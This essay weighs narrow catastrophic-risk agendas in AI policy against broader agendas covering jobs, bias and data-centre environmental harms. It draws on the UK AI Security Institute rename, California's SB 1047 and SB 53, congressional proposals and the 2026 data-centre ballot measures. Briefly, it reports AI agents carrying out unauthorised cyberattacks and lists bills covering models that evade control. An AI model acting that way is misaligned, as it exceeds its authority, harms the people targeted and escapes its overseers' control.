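Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win support, even for safeguards against extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily imagine themselves in an extinction scenario. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, and people who report more concern won't necessarily vote or protest.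 But if the researchers are right, advocates of a narrow agenda have a practical reason to talk about a wider range of harms.

### Money, expertise and access to politicians

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, worry mainly about institutions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to reasoning like Bostrom's, in which even a small chance of extinction outweighs any present harm. They add that analysts may neglect dangers with complicated causes, such as rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a larger threat. This resembles Kasirzadeh's argument about cumulative catastrophe.

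They cite funding and political access as evidence. By their account, the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 the foundation's fellowship programme placed a technology specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. They also complain that an influential essay on preparing for very advanced AI covers autocracy, new weapons and even competition for resources in space, but not the environmental damage from AI's energy use.

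This shows that people concerned about catastrophe gained influence, but not that anyone else lost it. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator's project, and without its interest in AI it might have spent the $336 million on global health, which would not have helped towns with a new data centre. The Senate forums that Heinrich helped to lead also covered jobs, elections and privacy.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets a similar standard of proof. Critics have to show that talk of existential risk caused some change, such as more investment in AI, and that the change drew attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. The critics' argument is stronger when technology executives use distant dangers to argue against regulation and for self-regulation, which could well delay action on present harms.

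The best evidence for the critics may come from the EU's Code of Practice. One reason given for making discrimination an optional risk to assess was that companies already had frameworks built around the four risks that stayed mandatory. An agenda that began with concern about catastrophe had therefore become a template for law, which made other harms harder to add. Nobody knows whether the companies would have accepted a broader Code without those frameworks, or would have fought any Code at all.

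The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reaches a similar view of the research. The experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but they don't show what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study this by tracking foundation and agency budgets over time, or by comparing the hours legislative committees spent on each kind of harm before and after 2023.

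### The UK institute's new name

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The responsible department said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

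It is hard to tell how much this changed the institute's work. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said the work "won't change", and Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying its focus had been on security from the start. If they are right, the government mostly changed how it described the institute. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Days earlier, US Vice-President JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation of AI, so the new name may also have been meant to appeal to the US government.

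A focus on security can lose some supporters even as it attracts others. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the narrower remit of the UK's AI Security Institute. AI Now, an American research institute, pointed to the UK body's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and argued that using advanced AI for national security creates security risks of its own.

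Since then the institute has kept its access to leading developers, but the government has not given it power over them. The AI Security Institute described plans to develop technical standards with industry in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A month later a cross-party committee of MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists gaps in British policy. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Others include the lack of statutory powers to examine models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development.

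The narrower remit may have protected the institute from cuts or from hostility in Washington, but no one can know what would have happened under the old name. The narrower remit has not led to a law on the most capable models. The environment lost little from the change, because environmental harm had never been prominent in the institute's remit.

### Why the International AI Safety Report dropped the environment

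The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, also became narrower. The 2025 edition had a section on the environment among its systemic risks, alongside the labour market, market concentration, privacy and copyright. It described general-purpose AI as a moderate but rapidly growing contributor to environmental damage through its energy use. The 2026 edition has no section on the environment.

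Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement the work of other bodies and concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Environmental damage from data centres is a poor fit for that focus, and energy agencies already track it in more detail than a general report on AI could. The 2026 edition still covers some indirect harms, such as AI's effects on jobs and human autonomy.

The change therefore reflects a division of labour among researchers more than a judgement that environmental harm is small. It doesn't seem to have won the report more political backing, since the US government supported the first edition but declined to endorse the second.

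### California's two bills

People often cite California as proof that a modest AI safety law can pass where an ambitious one fails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

SB 1047 and SB 53 cover much the same harms. SB 1047 applied to mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and to conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it, when these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Finally, it covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. SB 53 leaves out that last category and raises the financial threshold to $1 billion, but it explicitly includes a model that evades control. Neither bill covers environmental damage in its own right, or gradual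 harm to the economy.

The larger difference between the bills is in their requirements for developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, have yearly outside audits, and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued those that didn't comply. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

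Newsom's explanation of the veto also counts against the idea that the first bill covered too much. He complained that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In that respect, he thought it was too narrow. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, so this objection can't fully explain why he vetoed the first bill but signed SB 53.

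Other things changed between the two bills. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the group favoured transparency in its 2025 report. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. California's experience is good evidence that lighter duties make a law easier to pass. But we can learn little from it about whether adding environmental harms would have made passage harder, because nobody tried to add them.

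### Proposals in Congress

An agenda that covers few harms can also place heavy duties on developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under it, federal agencies would define levels of hazard for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, and set the safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

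The narrow list seems intended to make this degree of intrusion acceptable. The examiners would be "strictly focused on national security, not content moderation or business decisions", which addresses a common fear about regulators inside technology companies. The proposal names no author or sponsor, so it doesn't show how many legislators would support this compromise. Its comparison with nuclear power only partly supports a narrow list, because American nuclear regulators review a plant's environmental effects as well as its safety and security.

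A short list has some support in industry. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, lists cyberattacks, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment as concerns. A company might prefer such a list because it considers these dangers the gravest, or because it already tests for most of them. Either way, a narrow law would be easier to pass than one that also limited where the company could build.

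Both parties have shown interest in the danger from AI models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks on a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in the same week, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. AI agents had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks that summer, and these incidents may have done more to bring the parties together than any choice between a narrow and a broad agenda.

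Some senators also have broader plans. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is seeking to lead the Senate's Democrats, went further in November. In a letter to a colleague, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), he promised protection from high electricity bills caused by data centres, action against AI scams, and mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies' models. The letter contains no bill text.

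| Measure | Harms covered | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, comparable grave harms | Shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and listed crimes, evading control | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Federal safeguards and examiners inside companies | Proposal |
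| Van Hollen's plan | Risks from leading models, scams, electricity bills | Independent evaluation; other duties unspecified | Letter |

Only one of these is law. It is narrow and light, so it can't show which of the two qualities mattered more.

### What voters did about data centres

At least locally, the campaign against data centres has produced laws faster than the campaign for safe models has. In November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 47 measures to restrict or suspend data centre construction, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*. About 77% of voters supported the restrictions. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, give inconsistent counts of how many measures passed. One count is 44. The other is at least 38, with one measure defeated and eight still undecided.

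Those results are impressive, but they come from only 265,967 votes, or fewer than 6,000 per measure. People are also most likely to put a moratorium (a temporary ban) on the ballot where a project has already angered the neighbours. For national opinion, Slade and colleagues cite a March Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans disapproved of data centres and 72% of respondents gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons. That category combines people worried about the climate with people who dislike the noise, so it can't show how many would support broader environmental causes.

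Data centres also featured in larger races. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns mentioned them in television advertisements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that many winners promised restrictions. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well across the country that night, so these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres. The policy newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

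Analysts disagree about what the voters wanted. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, emphasised data centres' water use and heat, and anger at wealthy technology executives. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, described a Texas campaign largely about public money. One target was a sales tax exemption projected to cost about $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money and gave billions to data centres. Texas could satisfy those voters by ending the exemption, without changing the data centres' emissions or the AI models.

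These mixed motives help explain why the opposition crosses party lines, as Mathis noted in July 2026 (*Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*). A conservative farmer and a climate campaigner can oppose the same data center for different reasons. The broad agenda, like the narrow one, therefore has support in both parties.

### Joining environmental and safety aims

Some politicians have tried to connect the two causes. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, mainly so that democracy could catch up with the technology and workers could share in its benefits. That month, more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a similar halt because of electricity prices, water and the climate. Conley (2026) reported in *‘Hit the Brakes’* that in September 2026 Sanders demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence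 because "the future of humanity is at stake". A ban on building data centres could serve both causes, since AI companies need them to train larger models.

A ban on new data centres would serve the safety aim only indirectly. A local ban may just move the project, along with its pollution, to another county or country. Even a national ban would leave existing data centres running, and a developer could use them to train a dangerous model without any new test or safeguard. A pause in training, in turn, would do little about the environmental effects of the electricity used to run existing models.

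The alliance between safety campaigners and opponents of data centres could also break up. If technology companies paid for their own clean power and stopped raising their neighbours' bills, many of these opponents would have what they wanted. Safety campaigners who had relied on them would have fewer allies and no rules on models. Some legislators already treat data centres as a separate subject. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a single large bill on their electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026), a telecommunications news site.

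Whether to combine the causes in one bill depends partly on how close each is to passing alone. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 support safety tests for AI models, 45 support limits on data centres, and 25 of these support both. Each bill would fail by itself, but a combined bill would start with 25 votes and could pass if 26 of the 40 members who wanted only one half accepted the other in exchange. If 55 members supported safety tests, that bill would pass alone, and adding limits on data centres could only put it at risk. In September 2026 it looked as though a bill on catastrophic risk might win a majority in both parties, which was a reason to keep it separate. Democrats now expect to control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they want action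 on AI. A package like Van Hollen's may therefore have better prospects than before, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

The two causes overlap most clearly in their need for information. Residents and environmental regulators want to know how much power and water a data centre uses. A regulator worried about dangerous models wants to know how much computing a company has and roughly what it is for. One law could require companies to report all of this, and a legislator could vote for it without agreeing with the other side about which harms matter most.
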